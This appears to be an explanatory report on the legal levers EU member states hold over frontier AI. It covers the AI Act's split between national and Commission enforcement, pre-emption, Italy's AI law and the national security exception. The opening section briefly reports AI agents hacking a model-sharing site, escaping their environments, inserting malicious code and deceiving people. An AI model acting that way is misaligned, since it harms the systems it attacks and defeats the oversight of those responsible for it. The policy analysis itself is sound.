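# What national governments in the European Union can do about frontier AI risk

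## How responsibility for frontier AI is divided between member states and the EU

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They write text and software, answer technical questions and, running as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments worry that these models will help criminals or hostile states break into computer systems, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or slip out of human control. The last worry is no longer wholly hypothetical. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has cited other cases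 from the same summer in which agents escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

The EU's institutions and its 27 member states share responsibility for these risks. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds companies directly in every member state, and only the European Commission enforces its rules on the most capable models. Member states remain responsible for national security, intelligence and most public spending. A national government would therefore have to answer to its voters for an AI-enabled attack on its hospitals, but would have little direct legal power over the company whose model the attackers used.

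### Where the EU may act

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU may act only within the powers, called competences, that its member states have conferred on it. Under Article 4(1), all other powers remain with the member states. The second founding treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012), or TFEU, sorts the EU's competences into types, which determine how much a national government may still do once the EU has acted.

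Only the EU may legislate on trade with the rest of the world, and a member state may act only if the EU empowers it to or in order to carry out EU law. For example, an EU regulation lists the civilian goods and software with military uses that need an export licence, and national authorities decide on the applications. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the EU also has the sole power to conclude international agreements that may affect its common rules, so a member state probably could not sign a binding treaty on the duties of model developers by itself. Member states can still lead political initiatives. Finland and Norway, which is not an EU member, led a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, and Uuk reports that 20 other countries signed it.

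The internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states, is a shared competence. Both the EU and the states may legislate, but under Article 2(2) TFEU the states may do so only to the extent that the EU has not, so each new EU law can leave them less room. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the usual basis for harmonisation (replacing differing national rules with one EU rule). Smuha (2025) writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the EU wanted to close gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and feared that member states would break up the internal market by writing their own AI laws. Member states may therefore restrict AI systems only where the Act expressly allows it, for example through laws that protect workers more strongly.

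Under Article 4(3) TFEU, the EU may run research programmes without preventing the states from running their own, an arrangement known as parallel competence. A government can pay for AI safety research or buy computing capacity for its universities whether or not the EU does the same, although EU limits on subsidies to companies still apply. In civil protection, education and industrial policy, the EU may only support and coordinate the states' own action, and may not harmonise their laws. Planning for emergencies, including those caused by AI, is therefore mainly a national responsibility.

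National security is the largest power the member states have kept. Article 4(2) TEU makes it "the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even in this area, Article 4(3) TEU obliges governments to avoid measures that could jeopardise the EU's objectives.

Frontier AI fits awkwardly into this scheme because models are products on the internal market, where the EU has harmonised the rules, while the worst harms that governments fear from them are a matter for security services, which the EU does not run. In fields where the EU and the states share responsibility, the treaties allow the EU to act only if the states cannot reach the goal well enough on their own and the scale of the problem makes the EU better placed to do so. This test, called subsidiarity, is fairly easy to pass for rules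 on models, because a handful of companies offer the same model in all 27 countries at once, and 27 separate evaluations of it would waste scarce experts' time. But every government then depends on one team in Brussels. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to Stan.

### Who does what in Brussels and in the capitals

The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and, in some fields, enforces them against companies itself. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, is a function of the Commission rather than a separate regulator. Under Article 3(47) of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. Decisions against developers are therefore made by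 a political body. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a public position on frontier AI in September 2026, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

National governments shape EU law through the Council, where one minister from each state votes, and share that work with the directly elected European Parliament. The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which takes at least fifteen governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a change to the AI Act takes at least four governments, so no single one can veto it. The heads of state or government also meet as the European Council, which sets political priorities but does not legislate.

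Member states also act jointly through the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Each state sends one representative, and one of the representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office provides the secretariat, prepares the agenda and attends without a vote. The Board advises and coordinates but cannot give orders to companies. It has two roles in the oversight of frontier models. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model, and it gives the Commission its opinion on "qualified alerts", which are formal warnings from a scientific panel of independent experts, for instance that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission chooses the panel's members, but national authorities may call on them for help with their own enforcement work, sometimes for a fee.

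ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps national cybersecurity agencies cooperate and prepare for attacks. Its formal role under the AI Act is small. It has a permanent seat on the advisory forum, through which companies, civil society groups and academics advise the Board and the Commission, but it has no power over model developers.

National governments spread the work more widely. Interior and defence ministries usually oversee the security services, while research ministries control grants and much of the public computing capacity. Each state must also name at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act's rules on AI systems in its country, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems. A state can give these roles to any public body. *The AI Act* (Zenner, 2024) gives the example of Germany, which chose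 its Federal Network Agency for market surveillance and its national accreditation body for notification. These authorities must act independently, so a minister cannot simply tell one to pursue a particular product.

Zenner counted 88 tasks for the national level, none of which is enforcing the rules on frontier models. They include 18 for setting up the system, 7 concerning national law and secondary legislation, 55 kinds of enforcement activity and 8 for later evaluation.

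### The AI Act's two tracks

The Act separates AI models from AI systems. A model is what a company such as OpenAI trains. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, and it may run on somebody else's model. The split is partly a result of timing. The Commission's draft of April 2021 was essentially a product safety law, with stricter requirements for riskier uses and no rules on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators then added obligations for the companies that make general-purpose models, as Smuha recounts.

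National authorities mainly enforce the rules on AI systems, much as they enforce safety rules for toys or machinery. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and data behind a high-risk system, evaluate the system, order its maker to fix it, and take it off the national market if the maker does not. Other states or the Commission may object to such a measure, and the Commission then decides whether it stands.

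Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. If the model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, test it by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

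To enforce these rules, the Commission may demand information from a provider, test its model directly, ask for the source code, and request that the provider restrict or withdraw the model. Since 2 August 2026 it can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No national regulator could have opened such an inquiry into their models under the AI Act.

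The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office now has sole charge of systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Even where one company made both the system and the model, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts. They also still supervise systems provided by police forces, border authorities and, in connection with their financial services, banks, as well as nearly everyone who only uses a system. National governments accepted this loss of power when the Council adopted the text on 29 June 2026.

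Suppose a French firm uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that sorts job applications, and sells the tool to recruiters. The French authority supervises the firm and the recruiters, and the Commission supervises OpenAI's model. If OpenAI sold the same tool itself, the Commission's AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool, and the French authority would supervise only the recruiters.

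A national authority that runs into the Commission's territory can ask for help:

- If it suspects that a system under the AI Office's sole charge breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.
- If it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.
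- It may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer.

When a company obstructs an on-site inspection by the AI Office, national authorities must in turn assist the Office, with the police if necessary.

### The levers a national government holds

Outside the AI Act, a national government has more freedom to act, but few of its powers compel a model developer to do anything. Many depend on the developer's agreement. A developer may accept safety conditions because it wants a public contract, or let a state body test its model because it sees some benefit in cooperating. These powers are quick to use because they need no new EU law, but unreliable because the developer can often withdraw. Export and investment controls do bind companies, but they apply to a developer only when it exports a controlled item or takes part in a deal that the state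 screens.

| Lever | Legal basis | Who holds it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws touching AI | What the AI Act leaves open, such as worker protection under Article 2(11) | National parliament and government | Companies, within narrow limits |
| National security powers | Article 4(2) TEU; Article 2(3) AI Act | Government, security and intelligence services | Mainly the state; a developer only where a national security law reaches it |
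| Enforcement against AI systems | Articles 70, 74 and 79 AI Act | Market surveillance authority | Makers and users of systems, but not a developer in its role as maker of a model |
| Requests to the AI Office or Commission | Articles 75 and 88(2) AI Act | Market surveillance authority | No developer; the AI Office must answer some requests by a deadline |
| Votes and advice in Brussels | Article 16 TEU; Articles 65 and 66 AI Act | Ministers in the Council; representative on the AI Board | Developers, but only once the Council and Parliament pass a law; Board advice binds nobody |
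| Cybersecurity supervision | National law implementing EU cybersecurity directives | National cybersecurity agency or sector regulator | Operators in listed sectors such as energy and health; a developer only if it falls within one |
| AI safety institute and model testing | The state's power to organise its own bodies; Article 4(3) TFEU for research | Usually a ministry | Only the state; developers take part by agreement |
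| Arrangements with other governments on testing | The state's own powers, within Article 3(2) TFEU | Government or safety institute | Only the governments that sign |
| Public compute and research funding | Article 4(3) TFEU, within EU subsidy rules | Research ministry or funding agency | The state, and recipients through the terms of a grant |
| Public procurement | National law implementing EU procurement directives | Ministries and agencies as buyers | A developer or supplier, by contract, if it wants the sale |
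| Export controls | EU regulation on goods with civilian and military uses | National licensing authority | Any company that exports a controlled item |
| Screening of foreign investment | National screening law, within an EU framework | Government, often the economy ministry | The investor and the company it wants to buy into |

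## Checking whether a national rule on AI is lawful under EU law

A national government can pass a law on frontier AI, but EU law limits what it may contain. Before a draft reaches parliament, a ministry's lawyer would ask five questions in order. Does the AI Act already cover the matter? Does the Act expressly leave member states a choice? Can the rule rest on another body of law, such as cybersecurity, labour or criminal law? Must the government notify the Commission of the draft? If the Act blocks the rule, could the treaty's narrow exception for stricter national rules still allow it?

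### Why the AI Act displaces national rules

An EU directive sets a result that each state passes its own law to reach, whereas a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every state. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Variola* (1973) that a state may not re-enact a regulation as national law, because people would no longer see that the rule comes from the EU. Agrati (2025) explains in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* that states may still pass measures to carry out a regulation, provided these do not hinder its direct application, hide its origin or exceed the discretion it grants. A national AI law can therefore be unlawful for repeating the Act as well as for going beyond it.

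Lawyers call this displacement pre-emption, and its reach depends on how much of a field the EU meant its rules to cover. Under recital 1 of the AI Act, states may restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems only where the Act expressly allows it. Recitals explain a law and are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles. The binding text on the European Commission's *Article 1* page states that the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market, and lays down "harmonised rules" for selling AI systems, putting them into service and using them. If Poland demanded an extra certificate for chatbots that already met the Act, a Portuguese firm without one could sell its chatbot at home but not in Poland.

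Recital 1 mentions only AI systems. The bar on national rules for general-purpose AI models comes from another line of Article 1, which lays down harmonised rules for placing those models on the market, and from the Commission's exclusive power to enforce those rules.

Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act displaces national law. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, a law firm's commentary, treats the Act as maximum harmonisation, meaning that member states may add nothing. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, accepts that the choice of a regulation points that way, but notes that the Act leaves states a good deal of room and concludes that its harmonisation is neither strictly minimum nor strictly maximum. The dispute matters much less for frontier models, where the Act leaves states almost no room, than for rules on hospitals, courts or schools.

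### Running the check

A ministry cannot assume that it is free to regulate a use of AI just because the Act puts no duties on that use. Burelli argues that the Act covers all AI systems, including those it puts no duties on, because it applies across every sector. The exceptions are fields that the Act expressly excludes, such as defence and national security. The lawyer's first job is therefore to read the exclusions in Article 2, which also cover systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, and any research, testing and development that takes place before a product reaches the market.

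The next step is to check whether the Act expressly lets states make such a rule. According to Zenner, the main options let states protect workers more strongly, decide whether the police may use live facial recognition in public places, set tighter limits on facial recognition in recorded footage, and set penalties for breaches of the Act. None of these options lets a state add duties for developers of general-purpose models.

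Where the Act offers no option, the rule may still rest on other law. Under Recital 9, the Act does not affect national laws that limit the use of AI incidentally, so long as they are not specific to AI and pursue a public interest other than the Act's own. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors. Criminal law also remains largely national, since Article 83 TFEU allows the EU to set only minimum rules, and only for certain crimes. States have more room in cybersecurity. The NIS2 Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, obliges operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cyber risks, and its Article 5 allows states to demand a higher level of security (minimum harmonisation). However, the rule must genuinely belong to the area of law it relies on. A ministry cannot make an unlawful product rule lawful by putting it in the criminal code, because courts look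 at its effect on the market.

Then comes notification. Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, a government must send the Commission any draft "technical regulation", a term that covers requirements for products and rules aimed at online services. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The government sends the draft and its reasons, and may not adopt it for three months after the Commission receives it. This is the standstill period.
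2. The Commission and the other member states may comment. If one of them thinks that the draft would obstruct the internal market, it can issue a "detailed opinion".
3. A detailed opinion extends the standstill to four months for rules on online services and to six months for most product rules. The government must report how it will respond.
4. If the government later makes the text significantly stricter, it must notify again.

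States can use an urgent procedure for serious and unforeseeable dangers to public health or safety. If a state fails to notify a technical regulation at all, national courts must refuse to apply it, as the Court held in *CIA Security* (1996). Ministries therefore have good reason to notify when in doubt. In March 2026 Italy even notified the *Guidelines for the adoption of Artificial Intelligence in public administration* (2026), which its digital agency, AgID, had written for the state's own offices.

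The last resort is Article 114 TFEU, the Act's legal basis. Under Article 114(4), a state may keep a stricter rule that it already had when the EU harmonised the field, on grounds that include public security and public health. Under Article 114(5), a state that wants to introduce a new rule must show new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU acted. In both cases the state must notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject the rule. If the Commission does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved.

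This route is practically closed for frontier AI. No member state appears to have had rules on frontier models when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so there are no earlier rules to keep. A new rule cannot rely on public security, and it must address a problem specific to the state, whereas a dangerous model is equally dangerous in every member state. The Austrian region of Upper Austria tried this route in 2003 to keep out genetically modified crops. The Commission refused, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007 because the region had shown neither new evidence nor a problem specific to it.

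### Three draft rules

A national law that forbade the release of any frontier model without a licence from a national regulator would be unlawful. The AI Act harmonises the conditions for placing such models on the market, and it neither requires a licence nor lets states add one. Directive 2000/31/EC also forbids states to require online services to get prior authorisation. In 2023, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok had brought against Austria's media regulator, the Court of Justice held that a state may not impose general duties on online services based in another member state. OpenAI, for example, contracts with European users through an Irish company. If a government passed such a law anyway, the Commission could take the state to the Court, and any national judge would have to set the licence requirement aside.

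A licence for *training* a frontier model is harder to rule out. Article 2 excludes development before release from the Act, so a government could use Burelli's reasoning about excluded fields to argue that the EU has left states free to regulate it. But recital 1 lists development among the things that states may not restrict, and the Act's duties for models with systemic risk already affect how companies build them. A government that tried this would risk a test case in court. Even if it won, the licence would cover only companies that train models on its territory, and most frontier developers train theirs elsewhere.

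Whether a national government can require security testing of AI in the power grid depends on whom the law binds. The Act classes AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and sets requirements for its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A national law that made suppliers pass a state test before selling such a system would add to those requirements, so the Act would override it. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the requirements to December 2027, but that probably does not let governments set their own in the meantime, because the EU chose the new date deliberately too.

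The same government could instead require grid *operators* to test any software that can change how the grid runs, before they connect it and regularly afterwards. This would be lawful under Article 5 of NIS2, provided it is consistent with the EU's separate cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows. The rule would cover an agent built on a frontier model as well as ordinary control software, without needing to mention AI. Operators would have to get the access they need for testing from their suppliers, so the duty would reach AI companies through their contracts. The ministry should notify the draft to the Commission, because Directive 2015/1535 exempts measures that only carry out binding EU law, but not extra requirements that a state adds.

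A member state can lawfully make harmful AI-generated imitation of a person a crime. The AI Act obliges companies to mark synthetic output and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but national law decides whether someone who seriously harms another person with a forged video should go to prison. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires states to criminalise at least the sharing of manipulated intimate images without consent. A ministry would usually not need to notify such an offence, because it applies to everyone and affects online services only incidentally. The offence could be unlawful if it covered every unlabelled deepfake, harmful or not, because it would then duplicate the Act's disclosure rule. Criminalising harmful imitation would also do little about frontier models themselves, because it punishes the user who does the harm.

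### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, is the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The government launched the bill in spring 2024, before the Council had approved the AI Act, and notified the Commission of it on 2 August 2024. The Commission issued its detailed opinion on 4 November, as the three-month period ended.

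Accounts of that opinion differ. According to Burelli, who worked from a parliamentary record, it concerned two provisions, one on labelling AI-generated content and one favouring suppliers that keep data in Italy. Hogan Lovells reports criticism of almost every main part of the bill, including its definitions, its limits on AI that is not high-risk and its plans for sanctions. This may be because the directive allows a detailed opinion only on technical regulations, while the Commission can make less weighty comments on the rest of a bill.

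Parliament gave way on most points. Agrati compares the successive versions of the law, and Italy's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, published the final text as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

| Subject | Draft that Italy notified | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated video and audio | An "AI" mark or announcement at the start and end of each broadcast | No such duty |
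| Public purchasing of AI | Preference for suppliers that process "critical data" in Italy | Buyers *may* prefer suppliers that process "strategic data" in Italy |
| Definition of an AI model | Italy's own, broader than the Act's | The Act's definition |
| Patients | A right to know that AI is in use, what benefits it brings and how it reaches decisions | A right to know that AI is in use |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and for legal research | Judges alone decide on law, facts and evidence |

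Parliament also removed a duty to keep certain systems on Italian servers. A committee of the lower house had pointed out, in the Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that this duty was hard to reconcile with the bill's promise to create no new obligations. But parliament did not follow the Commission on every point. Lawyers, architects and other professionals may still use AI only for supporting tasks, whatever the risk of the system, although Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission wanted this limit removed for AI that is not high-risk.

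What the law adds lies mostly in fields that the EU has left to the states. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. Employers must tell workers when they use it, and professionals must tell their clients. A state-backed fund may invest up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. The criminal provisions are the most forceful part:

- Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading deceptive AI-made images, video or voices of a person without consent faces one to five years in prison.
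- Deceiving people with AI so as to interfere with their political rights carries two to six years.
- Manipulating markets with AI carries two to seven years.
- For other crimes, the use of AI can count as an aggravating circumstance, for example where it hampered the victim's defence.

The law places no new duty on frontier developers, because Article 3(5) rules out any obligation beyond those in the AI Act for both AI systems and general-purpose models. Baker Botts attributes this clause to the Commission's scrutiny of the draft. The clause also prevents Article 3(6) from creating a separate duty on companies such as OpenAI, even though Article 3(6) calls cybersecurity throughout a model's life an essential precondition.

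Shortly before the final vote, Agrati still saw a risk of infringement proceedings, in which the Commission takes a state to the Court of Justice. The practical worry was that officials faced with an Italian rule and an EU rule on the same point would probably apply the Italian one, and companies would have to go to court to correct them.

The law also authorised the government to fill in details by decree, and Italy has come closer to regulating AI companies that way. The cabinet gave two draft decrees preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, as ADVANT Nctm's *AI* (2026) reports. One of them would make it a crime to omit safety measures in high-risk AI systems, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), which includes the draft and its explanatory report. The offence would apply to anyone who designs, trains,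 produces, sells or professionally uses a system without suitable technical safeguards or human oversight against changes to how it works. Prosecutors would have to prove a concrete danger. The penalty would be one to five years in prison if the danger is to individuals, and two to eight if it is to public safety or state security. Companies could face fines and a ban on public contracts.

This offence comes close to what the Act governs, because it attaches prison sentences to conduct that the Act already regulates. The best argument that it is lawful is that Article 99 of the Act requires states to lay down penalties. The offence applies to high-risk systems, so it would cover the maker of a frontier model only if the model formed part of such a system.

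The same draft would help people who sue over harm from AI by giving them access to evidence and, where a defendant broke the Act, a presumption that the breach caused the damage. Italy has room for this partly because the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the directive on AI liability it had proposed in 2022.

Other governments have been more cautious. Denmark's parliament passed a short law in May 2025 that mainly names the authorities for the AI Act and sets out their powers. Spain's government approved a draft bill in March 2025 that would set fines for breaches of the Act, including for unlabelled deepfakes. Both measures deal with tasks that the Act gives to member states.

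### One rulebook or a national fallback

Full harmonisation spares companies the split market that the EU feared when it wrote the Act. With 27 licensing regimes, a developer could face 27 timetables and perhaps 27 different decisions on the same model. There is also a safety argument for harmonising rules on frontier AI, because a strict licence in one country does not stop a criminal elsewhere from using the model to attack that country's hospitals. A small state would also have little leverage, since a developer could stay out of its market, while few would give up the whole EU market.

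The main objection is that states have lost their power to act, with no guarantee that the EU will use its own power in time. According to *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, the Act occupies nearly all the policy space for AI systems but imposes substantive duties on only a fraction of them, so it removes more regulation than it adds. The article presents this as an observation about the Act's purpose, not as a case against harmonisation. The timetable for models shows the problem in practice. According to Zenner, developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026, and no national authority could step in during that year.

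National laws would probably not have filled the gap before the Commission gained its powers. Italy needed about a year and a half to pass a law with no new duties for developers, and a state that began drafting a licensing requirement in 2024 might have finished only slightly before the Commission's powers began. The objection is stronger in an emergency. A national authority can order a dangerous AI system off its market, but the Act contains no such safeguard for general-purpose models, so a government can only ask the Commission to act. Article 114(10) TFEU provides for safeguard clauses of this kind "in appropriate cases", so the EU could extend one to models by amending the Act, without changing the treaties.

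## Using the national security exception

The AI Act's exception for national security, which the treaties leave to the member states, is only a partial way round these limits. Article 2(3) lets a state use AI for its own defence and security without following the Act, but gives it no power to make a developer test, delay or change a model.

### What Article 2(3) covers

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' competences on national security, whichever body a state entrusts with the work. The Act also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...". It also excludes systems that never enter the EU market but whose output, such as reports from an analysis tool running in the United States, is used in the EU exclusively for those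 purposes. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but left this paragraph unchanged.

The words "where and in so far" mean that the exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on the system itself. The same software can be outside the Act when a military headquarters uses it but covered when a town hall does. Under recital 24, which explains the exclusion, if an army takes a system that a company sells to civilians and uses it for defence, "with or without modification", that use falls outside the Act.

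The word "exclusively" mainly affects suppliers with more than one kind of customer. If a company sells a system for both national security and policing, it must make the system comply with the Act. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a company that offers live facial recognition for both purposes. An intelligence service may still use such a system for national security without having to comply with the Act.

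"Regardless of the type of entity" means that whether the Act applies depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it. If an intelligence agency hires a private firm to gather intelligence with live facial recognition, the firm's use is outside the Act. By contrast, a defence ministry that ran a chatbot to answer veterans' questions about their pensions would have to follow the Act. The Commission considers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, to be covered by the Act. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how it will probably argue, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes their emphasis on reading the exclusions narrowly.

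Under recital 24, the Act applies to a system built for national security if a body later uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. That body must make sure the system complies, and the Commission expects it to check before the new use begins.

The Act's exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release mention both AI systems and AI models, but its exclusion for security purposes mentions only systems. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore keeps all its duties, even if armies and intelligence services are among its customers. The Act is less clear about a model that a company builds only for a country's armed forces. A government would have to argue that the general reservation at the start of Article 2(3) covers such a model.

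### Where national security ends

The Act does not define national security, but the Court of Justice did in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), a 2020 judgment on French surveillance law. The Court described it as a state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country. The Commission's guidelines, drawing on other judgments, add that national security does not cover road safety or the running of the courts.

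Public security is separate from national security and is largely the job of the police. AI systems used for it must follow the Act. The two definitions overlap considerably, because public security also covers threats to state institutions, essential services and the survival of the population. The Court separates them by how serious and specific the threat is. National security involves a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security also covers the permanent, general risk of unrest or serious crime. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a supplier cannot apply this test when it puts a product on sale, because a threat may change category afterwards.

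Attacks that use frontier models will often be hard to classify. If a gang uses a model to break into hospitals and demand ransom, that is serious crime, and the AI tools police use to trace the gang fall under the Act. If a hostile state uses the same model to prepare a shutdown of the power grid, the target country's intelligence service can rely on the exception. The two attacks may look identical in the first days. For each AI system it treats as exempt, a government should record which threat the system addresses and which body uses it, so that it can defend the choice later.

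### Why EU law still applies to orders against companies

A government that wants to order a developer to submit a model for testing, or to hold back a release, needs a power to do so in national law. That law must be compatible with EU law even if its purpose is national security. The Court of Justice established this in a line of cases about states' demands for telephone and internet records from companies.

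In *Privacy International* (C-623/17), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a British law that let ministers order telecoms operators to pass bulk records of their customers' communications to the intelligence agencies. The British government argued that EU law did not cover its agencies' activities. The Court held that EU law applied because the British law imposed duties on private companies whose handling of data the EU already regulated. It also ruled out handing over everyone's records indiscriminately. On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court repeated that member states define their own essential security interests, but that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law.

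The Court still lets a state order operators to keep everyone's records for a limited period when the state faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable, if a court or independent body can review the order. When a state's own agencies intercept communications without imposing duties on operators, the EU's privacy rules for telecoms do not apply. National law governs instead, subject to the European Convention on Human Rights.

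Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law. As Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, while Article 2(3) extends it to private firms that work for the state. The case law interprets the treaties, which rank above the Act, so the Court could narrow the exception. Governments had sought an almost identical clause in 2021, in a draft regulation on electronic privacy that never became law.

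A reasonable reply is that the Court was deciding whether a state could escape EU rules that already covered the telecoms companies. It did not hold that the EU must regulate every contractor of an intelligence service, and legislators may choose how far their own regulation reaches. On this view, the exemption in Article 2(3) is valid but applies only to the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou also stresses that other law continues to apply. If an AI system uses personal data that private companies or the police first collected, EU data protection law still covers it. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* describes the reach of EU law over state surveillance as unclear, so the dispute will probably continue until a case reaches the Court.

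### Writing a national power that would survive in court

The closest precedent for a security power over technology companies comes from telecoms. Estonia passed a law requiring operators to get authorisation for the hardware and software in their networks. Its authorities then classed equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as high-risk and limited its use by the Estonian operator Elisa Eesti, which sued. In March 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, concluded in a non-binding Opinion that member states may exclude a manufacturer's equipment on national security grounds, but only if the measures are proportionate (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Ćapeta*, 2026).

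MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains the reasoning in more detail. The Estonian court had asked whether such security measures fall entirely outside the EU's telecoms code, and Ćapeta answered that they do not. The authorities must assess the specific risk, which may lie in the type of equipment, its maker or the maker's home country, and they must give reasonable explanations. Courts need not redo the technical and political assessment, but they must consider whether the operator had enough time to adapt and whether the burden on it was so heavy that the state should pay compensation. Estonia could support its case with the member states' joint risk assessments of 5G suppliers.

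Advocate General Andrea Biondi took a similar position in September 2026 on a Lithuanian law that keeps companies out of public contracts for security reasons. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Avocat général Biondi : l’exclusion des marchés publics pour des raisons de sécurité* (2026), a state may let its security body issue opinions that bind other authorities, but that body must assess each case individually and give reasons, and the company must be able to challenge the decision in court.

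Secret evidence makes these conditions harder to meet. In *ZZ* (2013), a case about an EU citizen whom Britain had refused entry, the Court held that the state must always tell the person the essence of the grounds against them. Hungary's immigration authorities have nevertheless relied on binding security opinions whose reasons neither they nor the foreigners concerned may see. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes the Court's latest ruling on that system as further strengthening the right to know. A developer could probably invoke similar rights against an order based on classified intelligence.

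A government can also have to pay damages for an order. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*, reported that a Copenhagen court had awarded damages to the operator TDC NET because the removal of Huawei equipment went beyond what the rules provided for.

A power over frontier models would be harder to defend than Estonia's, because the telecoms code requires member states to make networks secure, whereas the AI Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission alone. A permanent requirement to submit every model for national testing before release would therefore probably fail, whatever its stated purpose. The government's best argument would be that the Act does not affect national security competences, but Ćapeta rejected a comparable argument about the telecoms code. A temporary order that addressed a specific, documented threat and could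 be reviewed by a court would stand a better chance.

Governments could also bind the operator rather than the developer, as the Estonian measure did and as a testing duty on grid operators would. For example, a security order could forbid power companies from connecting a particular AI agent to their control systems. This would protect the systems the government most fears losing, though it would not keep the model off the market.

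### Article 346 TFEU

Article 346 TFEU is an older exception that lets a state depart from the treaties themselves, whereas Article 2(3) limits the scope of one regulation. Under Article 346, a state may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. The second provision is why a government can sometimes buy weapons without an open tender.

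The part on arms applies only to products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958, which includes military electronic equipment. In *InsTiimi*, a 2012 case about test equipment for the Finnish armed forces, the Court held that a product with civilian uses qualifies only if it was specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes. A model that steers missiles might qualify, but a commercial chatbot that soldiers use to summarise documents would not.

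The state must also justify its reliance on the article. Austria cited secrecy when it gave one company the contract to print passports without a tender. It lost in court in 2018 because it had not shown that a tender would endanger the secret information.

| Provision | What it allows a government to do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(2) TEU | Decide what its national security requires | EU law still applies to measures in fields that it governs |
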